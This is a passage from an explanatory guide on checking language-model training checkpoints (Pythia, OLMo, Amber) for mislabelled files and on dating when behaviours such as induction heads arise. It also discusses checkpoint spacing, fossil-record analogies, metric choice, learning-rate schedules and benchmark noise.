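Some labels are misleading even though the files are sound. The three v0 models with double-sized batches (160M, 410M and 1.4B) trained for 71,500 steps instead of 143,000, and EleutherAI renamed their checkpoints to match the other sizes. The v0 1.4B checkpoint labelled step 1,000 therefore comes from step 500, according to the copy of Pythia's project notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

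The step labels on the relabelled checkpoints correspond to the right number of tokens but are twice the real number of updates. An onset at "step 4,000" in the v0 1.4B model came after 8.4 billion tokens, as in the other sizes, but after only 2,000 updates. This affects claims about the number of weight updates and comparisons with the learning-rate schedule, but not claims about how much text a behaviour needs. Studies from early 2023 need particular care. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training*, an early analysis of Pythia checkpoints, warned that settings affecting the learning-rate schedule differed between sizes. It added that, after discussion with the Pythia team, these differences seemed unlikely to change its findings.

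The retrained 1B model is the only size that EleutherAI trained in bf16 rather than fp16. Both are 16-bit number formats, but bf16 covers a much wider range of values at lower precision. EleutherAI switched because the 1B model's loss in fp16 rose sharply late in training and didn't recover. If the 1B model behaves differently from its neighbours late in training, the number format and its unusually small number of layers are both possible reasons. Loading all the models in fp16 for uniformity would be a mistake, because training the 1B model failed in that format. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by running every size in 32-bit format.

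LLM360's Amber labels its checkpoints by checkpoint number rather than by step, so a researcher has to work out each checkpoint's token count from the training records before plotting it on the same axis as a Pythia checkpoint.

| What is wrong | Effect on the onset date | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Late weights under every label | Onset at or before the first checkpoint tested | Identical hashes; low loss at step 0 |
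| Early weights under a stretch of labels | Onset delayed to the end of the stretch, and apparently sudden | Identical hashes |
| Another run's weights under the right step | Onset of the other run, with no visible sign of error | Hashes that match the other run's files |
| One damaged file | False dip or false onset | Loss out of line with neighbouring steps |
| One missing file | Wider onset interval | List of branches |
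| Relabelled steps (v0) | Right in tokens, wrong in updates | Developer's notes on versions |
| Checkpoint number read as a step | Wrong in both tokens and updates | Training records |

### The checks in order

The first step is to pin the revision, which means recording exactly which version of a file the study used. Pythia users usually request a checkpoint by its branch name, such as "step3000", but the developer can attach new files to a branch at any time. The commit identifier, a long code that Hugging Face assigns to each saved state of a repository, always refers to the same files. *EleutherAI / pythia-1b*, a listing of that repository's history by the security company Protect AI, shows two uploads of the main weight file. If EleutherAI repairs a branch halfway through a study, researchers who recorded only its name may end up with old weights for some steps and new weights for others.

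Pinning also prevents a mistake that looks just like the 2.8B fault. If the loading code leaves out the revision, Hugging Face supplies the main branch, which for Pythia is the final checkpoint. A script that doesn't pass on the step will therefore test the finished model every time and produce a perfectly flat trajectory.

The next step is to get a hash of every weight file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. Two files with the same SHA-256 code are, for all practical purposes, identical. Hugging Face publishes these codes for large files, so a researcher can compare all 154 checkpoints without downloading about 875 gigabytes. The code for EleutherAI's final 2.8B file, which is 5.68 gigabytes, begins "ab496f1c". The researcher should still hash the files that the study loads,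 because the published codes describe the files on the server, not the local copies.

A file's hash depends on how the weights are stored as well as on their values. The same weights have different file hashes if they are saved in two formats or split into shards at different points. Hashing the weight values after loading them avoids this problem.

The hashes within a run should then all differ. Xun made this a condition for using any file. An early issue on Ecosyste.ms' list reports an apparent exception in Pythia, where steps 0 and 1 are identical in every model. The likely reason is that the learning rate starts from zero, so the first update changes nothing. Any other match within a run means that at least one of the labels is wrong. Such duplicates are a particular problem for studies that measure change between checkpoints. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability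 in Neural Training Dynamics*, compare the direction of successive changes in the weights. Two identical files would give a change of zero, which has no direction.

Distinct hashes don't prove that a repository holds the right model. The 2.8B shards would pass Xun's rule, because they form a genuine trajectory of the wrong model. To find this fault, a researcher also has to compare the hashes with those of related repositories, in this case the deduplicated one. That comparison would still miss near-copies, such as the single files whose weights were extremely similar but not identical to the deduplicated model's. Cosine similarity can detect these, but only later in training. Li's figures suggest that two separately trained 2.8B models score well below 0.99 by the end of training, although at step 1,000 even separate runs were still above that level.

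After checking the hashes, the researcher computes the loss of every checkpoint on the same passage of text and looks for values out of line with their neighbours. The loss at step 0 is easy to predict because an untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the step 0 loss should be close to the natural logarithm of 50,000, or 10.8. A much lower value means that the file comes from a trained model.

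Comparing these values with the developer's own log is a stronger test, but the log records the loss on training batches, not on the researcher's passage. Where the data order is public, the researcher can rebuild the batch that followed a checkpoint and compute the checkpoint's loss on it. The result should match the log except for small rounding differences. Pythia's training losses have been harder to obtain than its data. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the repository's issue list includes a request for the original loss curves and a later proposal, still open in that copy, to add them to the repository. EleutherAI does publish benchmark results by model and step, which can serve the same purpose, though an open issue titled "Wrong files in eval?" is a reason to check those too.

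Finally, the researcher should record every file that failed a check and what replaced it. Gupta and colleagues do the first part well. They name the two sizes they excluded, 2.8B and 12B, explain why, and present training histories only for the other four. They still used the final checkpoints of both excluded models to compare sizes. If they loaded the 2.8B model from the standard repository before any repair, Li's findings imply that they tested the deduplicated model or something very close to it.

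Xun discarded the records made from the faulty files and switched to what the preprint calls a "verified-healthy pinned revision". According to Li, the only good files for the standard 2.8B model were from v0, which come from a different training run. Recording the repository and commit would let readers tell whether the 2.8B trajectory belongs to the same version of the suite as the other sizes.

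## Dating when a behaviour arose

Even a sound set of checkpoints can only place the start of a behaviour between a checkpoint where the model lacked it and a later one where the model had it. The spacing of the checkpoints determines how wide this onset interval is, and where it falls depends on what the researcher counts as having the behaviour.

### From spaced checkpoints to an interval

The researcher should fix the criterion, meaning the test, the scoring method and the passing score, before looking at the trajectory. Most trajectories rise unevenly, so someone who picks the passing score afterwards can choose between several dates for when the behaviour arose.

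*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a preprint, defines onset as the first checkpoint at which a linear probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's hidden states. Reblitz-Richardson applied this rule to the 37 checkpoints of Ai2's early-training rerun of OLMo 2 1B. A probe that separates morally loaded words ("betrayed") from neutral ones ("greeted") reached the threshold at step 1,000. A harder probe, for moral meaning that depends on several words together (lying to "protect" a brother or to "humiliate" him), reached it at step 5,000.

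The passing score can be absolute, like this 0.70, or relative to what each run or test eventually reaches. An absolute score is the same for every run, but it may be harder to reach on some tests than on others. Accuracy levelled off at 0.96 on the loaded-word probe and 0.77 on the harder one. Since guessing gives 0.5, a score of 0.70 is 43% of the way from guessing to the final level on the loaded-word probe and 74% of the way on the harder one. Part of the 4,000-step difference may therefore come from the choice of passing score.

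A relative threshold avoids this problem but can depend on a single extreme value. Howe (2026), in the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated onsets at 50% of each run's maximum score, but a late outlier in one Pythia run made this rule fail. Suppose a score climbs to 10 and stays there, except for one faulty reading of 25 near the end. Half the maximum is then 12.5, so the rule dates the onset to the faulty reading. Howe switched to absolute thresholds throughout. Another remedy is to set the threshold as a fraction of the median score over the last several checkpoints, which one bad reading barely changes.

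The untrained model is also a useful baseline. When He and colleagues tested whether rows of the unembedding matrix encode word categories, they required an accuracy of at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above the accuracy at step 0, for three successive checkpoints.

Requiring a model to pass the test at three checkpoints in a row reduces the risk of mistaking luck for the onset of a behaviour. If a model without the behaviour passes by luck 5% of the time, the chance of at least one lucky pass over 20 checkpoints is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, but the chance of three in a row is less than 0.3%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually tested on the same questions and can repeat the same lucky guesses, so the real chance of three in a row is higher. The researcher still dates the onset to the first of the three passes, so the rule doesn't make the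 date later. However, it can't confirm an onset at the last two checkpoints, and it discards any behaviour that lasts for fewer than three.

The onset of a behaviour should be reported as an interval, in both steps and tokens, between the last checkpoint that fails the test and the first from which the model keeps passing. A midpoint would suggest precision that the record lacks. If the first trained checkpoint already passes, the record gives only a latest possible date. If no checkpoint passes, the behaviour would arise only with further training, if at all.

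### The induction-head case

Induction heads are the standard example of a dated onset. These attention heads continue repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability of B. This usually requires a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models they studied. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss briefly fell faster. The researchers chose the window by how quickly this ability was improving. The amount of training text doubles within the window, which looks narrow mainly because the full runs are so much longer.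 Yet accounts of the result stress its suddenness, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the ability as having "arrived abruptly".

Howe measured copying directly in five Pythia runs of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The test repeats a random sequence and measures how much better the model predicts it the second time, in nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). At step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, the advantage was almost zero, at 0.022 nats. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000 and 2.1 billion tokens, it was 9.7 nats, which means the repetition made the right token about 16,000 times as probable.

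The rise from 0.022 to 9.7 nats is large, but the record can't show whether it was sudden. A steady climb would pass Howe's threshold of 2 nats near step 610, while a jump could have come at step 520 or step 990. The two published checkpoints would look the same in each case.

More frequent checkpoints would settle when induction heads formed, but they have to come from a new run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a new training run of the 14-million-parameter Pythia, saved every 100 steps, which puts four extra checkpoints inside the gap. The run used the same text in a different order and on different hardware, so it can show how induction heads form in a model of this kind but not when they formed in EleutherAI's.

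Studies of the OLMo family give wider intervals, sometimes because the study used fewer checkpoints than Ai2 published. The table lists the release spacing and each study's chosen spacing separately. Howe's criterion is a copying advantage of 2 nats. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, instead looks for heads that attend at least 50 times as much to the correct earlier token as to a typical other position.

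| Run and study | Last checkpoint without | First checkpoint with | What sets the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M–410M, Howe | 1.07B tokens | 2.1B tokens | Release spacing |
| Pythia 1B, Xu | 1.07B | 6.3B | Sampled spacing |
| OLMo 1, Howe | 8B | 12B | About the release spacing |
| OLMo 2, Howe | 1B | 21B | Choice of checkpoints; finer ones exist |
| OLMoE, Xu | None published after initialization | 20B | First published checkpoint |

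Xu's main analysis of Pythia skips the two published checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so it dates induction too late, at about 6 billion tokens. A threshold check in the same preprint includes step 1,000, where one head already scores 125 times the baseline. By Xu's own criterion, then, the onset comes by 2.1 billion tokens, which agrees with Howe.

The published checkpoints of OLMoE, an Ai2 model that activates about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, cannot show when in the first 20 billion tokens of training its induction heads formed. The heads are already present at 20 billion tokens, and Ai2 published no earlier checkpoint from the trained model, so they could have formed at 2 billion tokens or at 19 billion.

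The date when induction heads formed also depends on how many heads are required. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo from July 2024, Xu finds two induction heads at 10 billion tokens and at least three at 23 billion. The preprint is inconsistent about the first head. Its text gives a date of about 10 billion tokens, but a table implies that one head already counted as an induction head at 2 billion.

The claim also determines what has to persist. At 20 billion tokens, the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE scored 165 and 156 times the baseline. By the end of training they scored only 3 and 1 times the baseline, and other heads had developed the same pattern. A rule requiring individual heads to persist would reject the early ones, but a rule requiring only that the model continue to have induction heads would not.

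The Pythia and OLMo 1 intervals don't overlap, so copying came later in OLMo 1 by token count. OLMo 1 used batches about twice as large as Pythia's, which could explain part of the delay. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) varied batch size and found that larger batches made induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. But copying also came later in OLMo 1 when measured in steps, at around step 2,000 to 3,000, so batch size can't be the whole explanation.

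A change can also look abrupt because the sampled checkpoints are far apart. Xu reports that in the July 2024 OLMo, the share of heads that are attention sinks, meaning they direct most of their attention to the first token, rose from 7% to 70% between 117 billion and 264 billion training tokens. The two measurements come from what Xu calls "two adjacent published checkpoints", but these are 70,000 steps apart. If Ai2 released this model's checkpoints every 1,000 steps, as it did for others in the family, there are 69 more between them.

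The same caution applies to *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), which counts heads that fetch information from far back in the text. Across 45 checkpoints of an OLMo 2 run, the count stays near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens and then rises about 3.5-fold. The preprint calls the rise abrupt but does not claim a formal phase transition. Its checkpoints are on average 86 billion tokens apart, more than a quarter of a whole Pythia run, and a change lasting that long could fit between two of them.

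### Forecasting the onset in a single run

Howe asked whether an early sign inside a model could predict when that run would learn to copy, and looked at the previous-token head because induction depends on it. In the five Pythia runs, the strongest previous-token score was already 0.37 at step 512, about ten times its baseline, while copying was still absent. Howe then fixed the thresholds and tested them on OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. In both, the previous-token head appeared at a checkpoint where copying was still below 2 nats.

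These results support an order of events but can't test a forecast for a single run. Each Pythia configuration in the study has only one run, and copying appears in the same interval in all five, so a forecaster who always answered "between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens" would be right every time without looking at any model. The public suites also contain no comparable runs in which something prevented copying, so they can't show how often the early sign is a false alarm.

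Repeated seeds alone wouldn't solve the problem. PolyPythias provides them for small models, but if its checkpoints follow Pythia's schedule, they may be too far apart to show differences in timing between seeds. In Howe's experiment, the slowest seed took 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest. Pythia's checkpoint at step 512 is followed by one at step 1,000, almost twice as many steps, so a difference of that size could fall between them.

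Howe therefore trained 45 small models on an artificial language and measured them often. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their seed. Ten more had two layers but were trained on text without repetition, so copying brought no benefit. The last five had one layer, which is too few to form an induction head. A model counted as having learned to copy once its advantage reached 2 nats at two successive measurements.

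All 30 seeds learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score passed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the seeds passed it in almost the same order as they later learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). None of the 15 blocked runs gave a false alarm. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the seeds equally well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, by which time the change was already under way.

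Howe used half of the seeds to turn the early sign into a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and that interval contained the onset in all 15 remaining seeds. Without the early sign, an interval would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover every seed. The same rule, fixed in advance, correctly predicted the onset in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text and in 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language.

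The forecast failed under other changes. Howe designed a language in which attention to the previous token helps even where copying can't develop, and the early sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where copying was blocked. Requiring a small rise in copying at the same time removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the delay between the sign and the onset, so the fixed delay of 975 steps no longer held.

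Across 80 runs, the sign appeared at a median of 84% of the time to onset. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional rule, which predicts onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the sign appears. The prediction held in all five runs at a new learning rate, but its range is wide. For a sign at step 5,500, it runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, nearly as wide as the full spread of the original 30 seeds. The proportional rule transfers better between training recipes but gives much less information about how one seed differs from another.

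The experiment covers one ability in tiny models trained on artificial text. Howe recorded the predictions, including several that failed, in a public code repository before the runs. This makes selective reporting less likely, but no outside body kept the record.

### What falls between checkpoints

A behaviour that appears and then vanishes may leave no trace in the published files. Suppose it lasts for d tokens and the checkpoints are s tokens apart. If it is equally likely to start anywhere between two checkpoints, the chance that at least one checkpoint catches it is

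P(caught) = d / s, for d smaller than s

and certain for anything longer. A behaviour that lasts for 0.5 billion tokens has a 24% chance of showing up at Pythia's regular spacing of 2.1 billion. At SmolLM3's 94.4 billion, the chance is 0.5%. To have a 95% chance of appearing in SmolLM3's record, a behaviour would have to last for about 90 billion tokens.

The spacing in this formula should be the gap between the checkpoints a study sampled, not between all those released. He et al. sampled the later part of OLMo 2's training mostly every 264 billion tokens, so a behaviour that lasted 0.5 billion tokens would have a 0.2% chance of showing up in a sampled checkpoint. Using every checkpoint Ai2 released would raise that chance to about 12%.

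Not finding a behaviour in a sparse record is therefore weak evidence that it never arose. If ten such short-lived behaviours arose at independent times, Pythia's regular checkpoints would miss all ten about 6% of the time, compared with 95% for SmolLM3's.

Requiring a behaviour to persist across three successive checkpoints makes short events even harder to find. The behaviour must last for at least two full gaps between checkpoints, which is 4.2 billion tokens in most of a Pythia run. Researchers looking for short-lived behaviours should therefore retest any checkpoint that seems to show one, using new questions each time, rather than require the behaviour to appear at neighbouring checkpoints too.

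A model can lose an ability it gained earlier in training. Howe's 70-million-parameter Pythia had an induction score of 0.93 soon after the onset but only 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. A study that stopped when the model first passed the test would miss this decline, and one that tested only the final model might date the ability wrongly or fail to detect it.

### When two onsets cannot be ordered

Checkpoints can show that behaviour A came before behaviour B only if the first checkpoint with A is no later than the last checkpoint without B. In Pythia, this holds for the previous-token head and copying, since the head is present at step 512 and copying isn't. It does not hold for the induction head and copying, because both appear between the same two checkpoints, where the induction score rises from 0.019 to 0.93. Theory suggests that the induction head comes first, but these checkpoints can't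 confirm it.

When one model's interval is much wider than another's, it can be impossible to tell which model learned a behaviour first. OLMo 2 learned to copy somewhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens into training, and OLMo 1 between 8 and 12 billion, so either could have been first.

Measurement noise can leave the order of two onsets uncertain even when the checkpoints seem close enough. Reblitz-Richardson places the harder moral probe at step 5,000 and a probe for correct grammar at step 6,000, and treats grammar as the last stage, but the data do not establish which came first. The moral date comes from an average over four splits of the test material into training and test sets. Taken separately, two splits gave an onset at step 4,000, before grammar, and two at step 7,000, after it. The average accuracy at step 5,000 was 0.709, just above the threshold, with a standard deviation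 of 0.025 between splits. The grammar probe had only one split.

Coarse checkpoints can show which of two events came first when the events are far apart. In the July 2024 OLMo, Xu found three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, while attention sinks reached half of all heads only after 117 billion. The size of the gap is less certain. Xu divides 264 by 23 and reports that the sinks came 11.5 times later. But the third induction head appeared between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and the sinks reached half of all heads between 117 and 264 billion, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 26.

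### First appearances in the fossil record

Palaeontologists have a similar problem with the first and last fossils of a species. In 1982, Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that the last known fossil of a species almost always predates its extinction, and that the error is larger for rare species. If many species die out at once, their last known fossils will be scattered over a range of earlier dates, and the extinction will look gradual. A post to the PaleoNet mailing list, *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*, concludes that first and last finds can't be used to distinguish a sudden extinction from a gradual one. The corresponding error for origins, where the first known fossil comes after the species arose, is called the Jaanusson effect or, according to Wikipedia's *Signor–Lipps effect*, the "Sppil-Rongis" effect, which is Signor–Lipps spelled backwards.

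A behaviour that starts out rare in a language model can seem to arise later than it did. If a model shows the behaviour in 1% of its answers, a test with 100 prompts will miss it 37% of the time. At 10% of answers, the test will almost never miss it. Two behaviours that began together could therefore seem to have begun at different times because one was more common.

Widely spaced checkpoints cause the opposite error by making separate events look simultaneous. In the Pythia 1B checkpoints Xu sampled, induction heads and the first sizeable group of attention sinks both appear at 6.3 billion tokens. Xu attributes the coincidence to the checkpoint spacing rather than to a shared transition.

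Palaeontologists also have a formula for how far a range may extend beyond its known fossils. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, assume that n finds lie at random within the true range, and write R for the distance between the first and last. With confidence p, the true start lies no more than αR before the first find, where

α = (1 − p)^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1

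If the true start were much earlier than the first find, some finds would probably have come from that earlier period. At 95% confidence, the range may extend back by up to 39% of its known length with ten finds, and by up to 19 times that length with two. The best single estimate extends it back by the average gap between finds.

Researchers have also used the formula outside palaeontology. For example, the *stratigraphic intervals* documentation for the software package tbea applies it to the dates when regions lost contact with each other. If a Pythia model can copy at every one of the 143 regular checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, the formula gives an α of 0.021. This puts the earliest plausible onset about 3,000 steps before step 1,000, or 2,000 steps before training began. The best single estimate is step 0, but the checkpoint at step 512 shows that the model couldn't copy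 yet.

The formula fails here because it leaves out the tests that found nothing. That makes sense for fossils, since an empty rock layer is poor evidence that an animal was absent. But a checkpoint that fails a reliable test is good evidence that the behaviour was absent, so the onset can't lie more than one checkpoint gap before the first pass. With many finds, the formula allows the onset to lie about three average gaps before the first find at 95% confidence, because random finds, unlike regularly spaced checkpoints, sometimes leave long empty stretches.

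Noisy measurements bring back some of the uncertainty, but Strauss and Sadler's assumptions don't fit it. They assume that false finds are extremely rare, but a noisy test can give a false pass well before the real onset. Their formula can only lengthen a range, so it would make this error worse. They also assume that finds are equally likely throughout the range, but a new behaviour is usually hardest to detect at the start. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warns that in this case intervals can be much less reliable than their stated confidence.

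Later methods relax the assumption. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* describes a method that requires an estimate of how likely a find is at each level, as well as continuous or nearly continuous sampling. Widely spaced checkpoints don't provide that sampling. *Adaptive Credible Intervals On Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown* estimates the likelihood of a find at each level from the positions of the finds themselves.

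A researcher with checkpoints has an easier option, because they can test the same checkpoint again. If 100 independent prompts produce no instance of a behaviour, its rate is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce at least one instance 95% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.3%. The last checkpoint "without" the behaviour should therefore be reported with an upper limit on the behaviour's rate. Otherwise the interval may date when the behaviour became common enough to show up in a small test.

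### Sharp change or sharp metric

How sudden an onset looks also depends on how the behaviour is scored. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The same arithmetic applies to the checkpoints of one run.

Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the score counts only complete answers. If each token has an independent probability p of being right, the chance of a complete answer is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model improves throughout, but if onset is defined as a score of 50%, it would be dated to the point where p reaches 0.93. A score based on the probability of each token would show the earlier progress.

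The all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized can't explain the jump in copying. Howe's copying advantage is a continuous score that rewards partial progress, and it still rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between two Pythia checkpoints. The attention patterns changed over the same interval. The two checkpoints are too far apart to show how the change unfolded, but in Howe's own runs, which were measured frequently, a gradual rise in copying preceded the steep one. Whether such an onset counts as sharp depends partly on how often it is measured.

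Continuous scores have problems too. He et al. point out that any score based on a model's output depends on the unembedding matrix, which is also still being trained. They tested whether the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia could choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a linear probe could tell from the hidden state, with near-perfect accuracy, whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb form was still at chance. A study of outputs would therefore date the ability later than a study of hidden states, even if it used a continuous score.

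Experiments by He and colleagues on small models suggest that this delay depends partly on the training recipe. When the unembedding matrix learned at a quarter of the normal rate, the model's output took until step 2,048 to catch up with what a probe could read, compared with step 1,024 or earlier in the other runs. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Changing one setting could therefore shift the onset measured from outputs while leaving the finished model about as good.

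Probes can mislead too, as Reblitz-Richardson found. The accuracy of the loaded-word probe hardly changed after step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson used a finer measure, how much random noise in the hidden states the probe could tolerate. This tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000, but it was nearly flat, at 13.8 and 15.0, after rescaling to account for changes in the size of the hidden states. A fixed amount of noise disturbs small values more than large ones, so the original fall could be mistaken for continuing change in how the model represents these words.

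The score used to date a behaviour should depend on the claim being made. The complete-answer score is right for a claim that a model became able to give complete ten-token answers, and a steep rise in that score is a real change for anyone who relies on those answers. If the claim is about when the model began to learn the task, a score that ignores partial progress will give too late a date. A claim about what the hidden states contain needs a probe, with the same probe run at step 0 for comparison. These measures can each give a different onset interval for the same run.

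## What a trajectory shows about its own run

A trajectory shows when a behaviour appeared in one run, but not how much data is enough to produce it. If a model first passes a test after 40 billion tokens, it doesn't follow that 40 billion tokens would be enough for another model, even one of the same size trained on the same text, because the token count isn't the only thing that changes along a run.

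### A checkpoint is not a shorter run

The learning rate, which scales each update, also changes during a run. Each update comes from a single batch, so part of it is error. While updates are large, these errors keep pushing the weights away from the best values nearby. When the updates shrink towards the end of a run, the weights settle closer to those values.

A model with a single weight w shows the size of the effect. Suppose the loss is ½hw², which is lowest at w = 0, and each batch gives the true slope, hw, plus a random error with variance σ². With learning rate η, each step is

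w ← w − η(hw + error)

After many steps the weight stops approaching zero and fluctuates around it. For small η, the fluctuation adds an average of about

ησ²/4

to the loss. This excess is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes nine tenths of it without teaching the model anything new. Starting with a tiny rate wouldn't help, because the weight would take much longer to get near zero at all. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same reasoning explains why developers keep the rate high for most of a run and lower it at the end.

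At 40 billion tokens, the learning rate has fallen in a run planned to end there but is still high in a run planned for 160 billion. Pythia's schedule, for example, follows a cosine curve from the peak rate down to a tenth of it, so the rate is still about 97% of the peak after an eighth of the run and 88% after a quarter.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, measured how this affects a comparison. They trained models on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, then took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 example questions and answers, then tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The general score in the table is the average accuracy on six benchmarks before fine-tuning. "One try" is the percentage of problems the model solved with a single answer, and "16 tries" is the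 percentage it solved at least once in 16.

| Model | General score | MATH level 1, one try | Level 1, 16 tries | MATH level 2, one try | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20B tokens, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40B tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

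The complete runs did better in all ten comparisons. The gap was about a third of a point on the general benchmarks but much larger in mathematics. At 40 billion tokens, the complete model solved almost twice as many level 1 problems in 16 tries as the checkpoint did.

The checkpoints also suggest a false trend. Their level 2 score over 16 tries fell from 12.64 at 20 billion tokens to 8.72 at 40 billion, so someone with only these two checkpoints might conclude that more pretraining made the model worse at learning mathematics. The complete runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens scored about the same as each other.

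The evidence is thin because the ten comparisons involve only two complete runs and one long one, and the single-try scores are so low that different results on a few problems could reverse their order. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the fact that the learning rate had not decayed. They also mention repeated data, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the learning rate. Still, the result is in the direction the mechanism predicts.

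A checkpoint can show that its run lacked an ability at 40 billion tokens, but not that a finished model trained on 40 billion tokens would lack it. To test whether a finished model would lack the ability without training one from scratch, a researcher can resume training from the checkpoint, lower the learning rate to near zero over a short stretch of the same data, and evaluate the resulting model. Doing this at several checkpoints gives a trajectory of finished models, although each has processed slightly more text than its checkpoint.

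The learning-rate schedule also affects how fast a model seems to be changing. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained probes for grammar and meaning on successive checkpoints of small Pythia models, then measured the angle between successive probes. The angle peaked around step 2,000, near the end of warm-up, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the angle roughly follows the learning rate, so the fall could come from smaller updates, from the models having largely settled how they represent language, or from both.

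### Differences too small to read

Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints when the learning rate has hardly changed. To measure this noise, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, take the scores m₁ to mₙ of a run's last n checkpoints on one benchmark and divide their standard deviation by their mean, m̄:

noise = √[ Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1) ] / m̄

Over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, saved 1,000 steps apart, the noise in scores on the science questions of ARC Challenge (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.021. If one checkpoint scores 42% and the next 43%, each score has a standard deviation of 0.021 × 42.5, or about 0.9 points. The standard deviation of their difference is √2 times as large, about 1.3 points. Even if the model hadn't improved, two checkpoints would differ by a point or more about 43% of the time. Chance becomes an unlikely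 explanation only when the gap reaches about 2.5 points.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the noise is only 0.005, so the same one-point gap at the same score would be more than three standard deviations. On Minerva MATH 500, a 500-problem mathematics test, the noise is 0.539. The ordinary variation between checkpoints is more than half the average score, so a score could double from one checkpoint to the next by chance. Noise also affects the general scores in the *EvoLM* comparison. On a similar average of nine benchmarks, OLMo 2 1B has a noise of 0.006, or about 0.3 points at a score of 49%, which is about the size of the gap between the complete runs and the checkpoints.

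Adding questions doesn't necessarily reduce the noise. Heineman and colleagues found less noise with 300 questions from ARC Easy than with about 30,000 model-generated questions. More questions reduce sampling error, but the model also changes a little with every update, and some answers flip back and forth. A confidence interval based only on the number of questions leaves out this variation.

If the errors of neighbouring checkpoints are independent, comparing the average of ten with the average of the next ten reduces the standard deviation in the ARC Challenge example from 1.3 points to 0.4, which is small enough to detect a one-point rise. But those 20 checkpoints span about 40 billion tokens, so averaging dates a change less precisely and is better for showing slow improvement than for showing when something began.

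A continuous score can reduce noise without this loss of precision. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They compared the spread of scores across different 1-billion-parameter models with the noise within a run. On Minerva MATH, switching to bits per byte raised the ratio of spread to noise from 1.9 to 88.6. But like other continuous scores, bits per byte can't show when the model began to solve the problems.

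Noise should be measured in the part of the run that the claim is about, since the last checkpoints may be steadier than earlier ones. Where scores are still climbing, though, the standard deviation mixes noise with progress. Heineman and colleagues also define a measure that avoids this, called total variation. It adds up the sizes of all the changes between successive checkpoints, subtracts the net improvement, and divides by the number of changes, so a steady climb gives zero. For scores of 40, 42, 41 and 43, the changes add up to 5 points and the net improvement is 3, which leaves 2 points over three changes, or about 0.7 per change.

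About five checkpoints are enough for a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For OLMo 2 7B, the estimate from 20 checkpoints was reliably within 20% of the value from all 30 on most benchmarks.

### One run is one sample

Noise between checkpoints indicates how precisely a researcher can measure one run, but not what another run would have done. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that were noisy from checkpoint to checkpoint also tended to vary more between runs. Researchers can therefore use checkpoint noise to identify unreliable benchmarks with little extra compute, though a run can still go wrong in ways that its last few checkpoints don't reveal.

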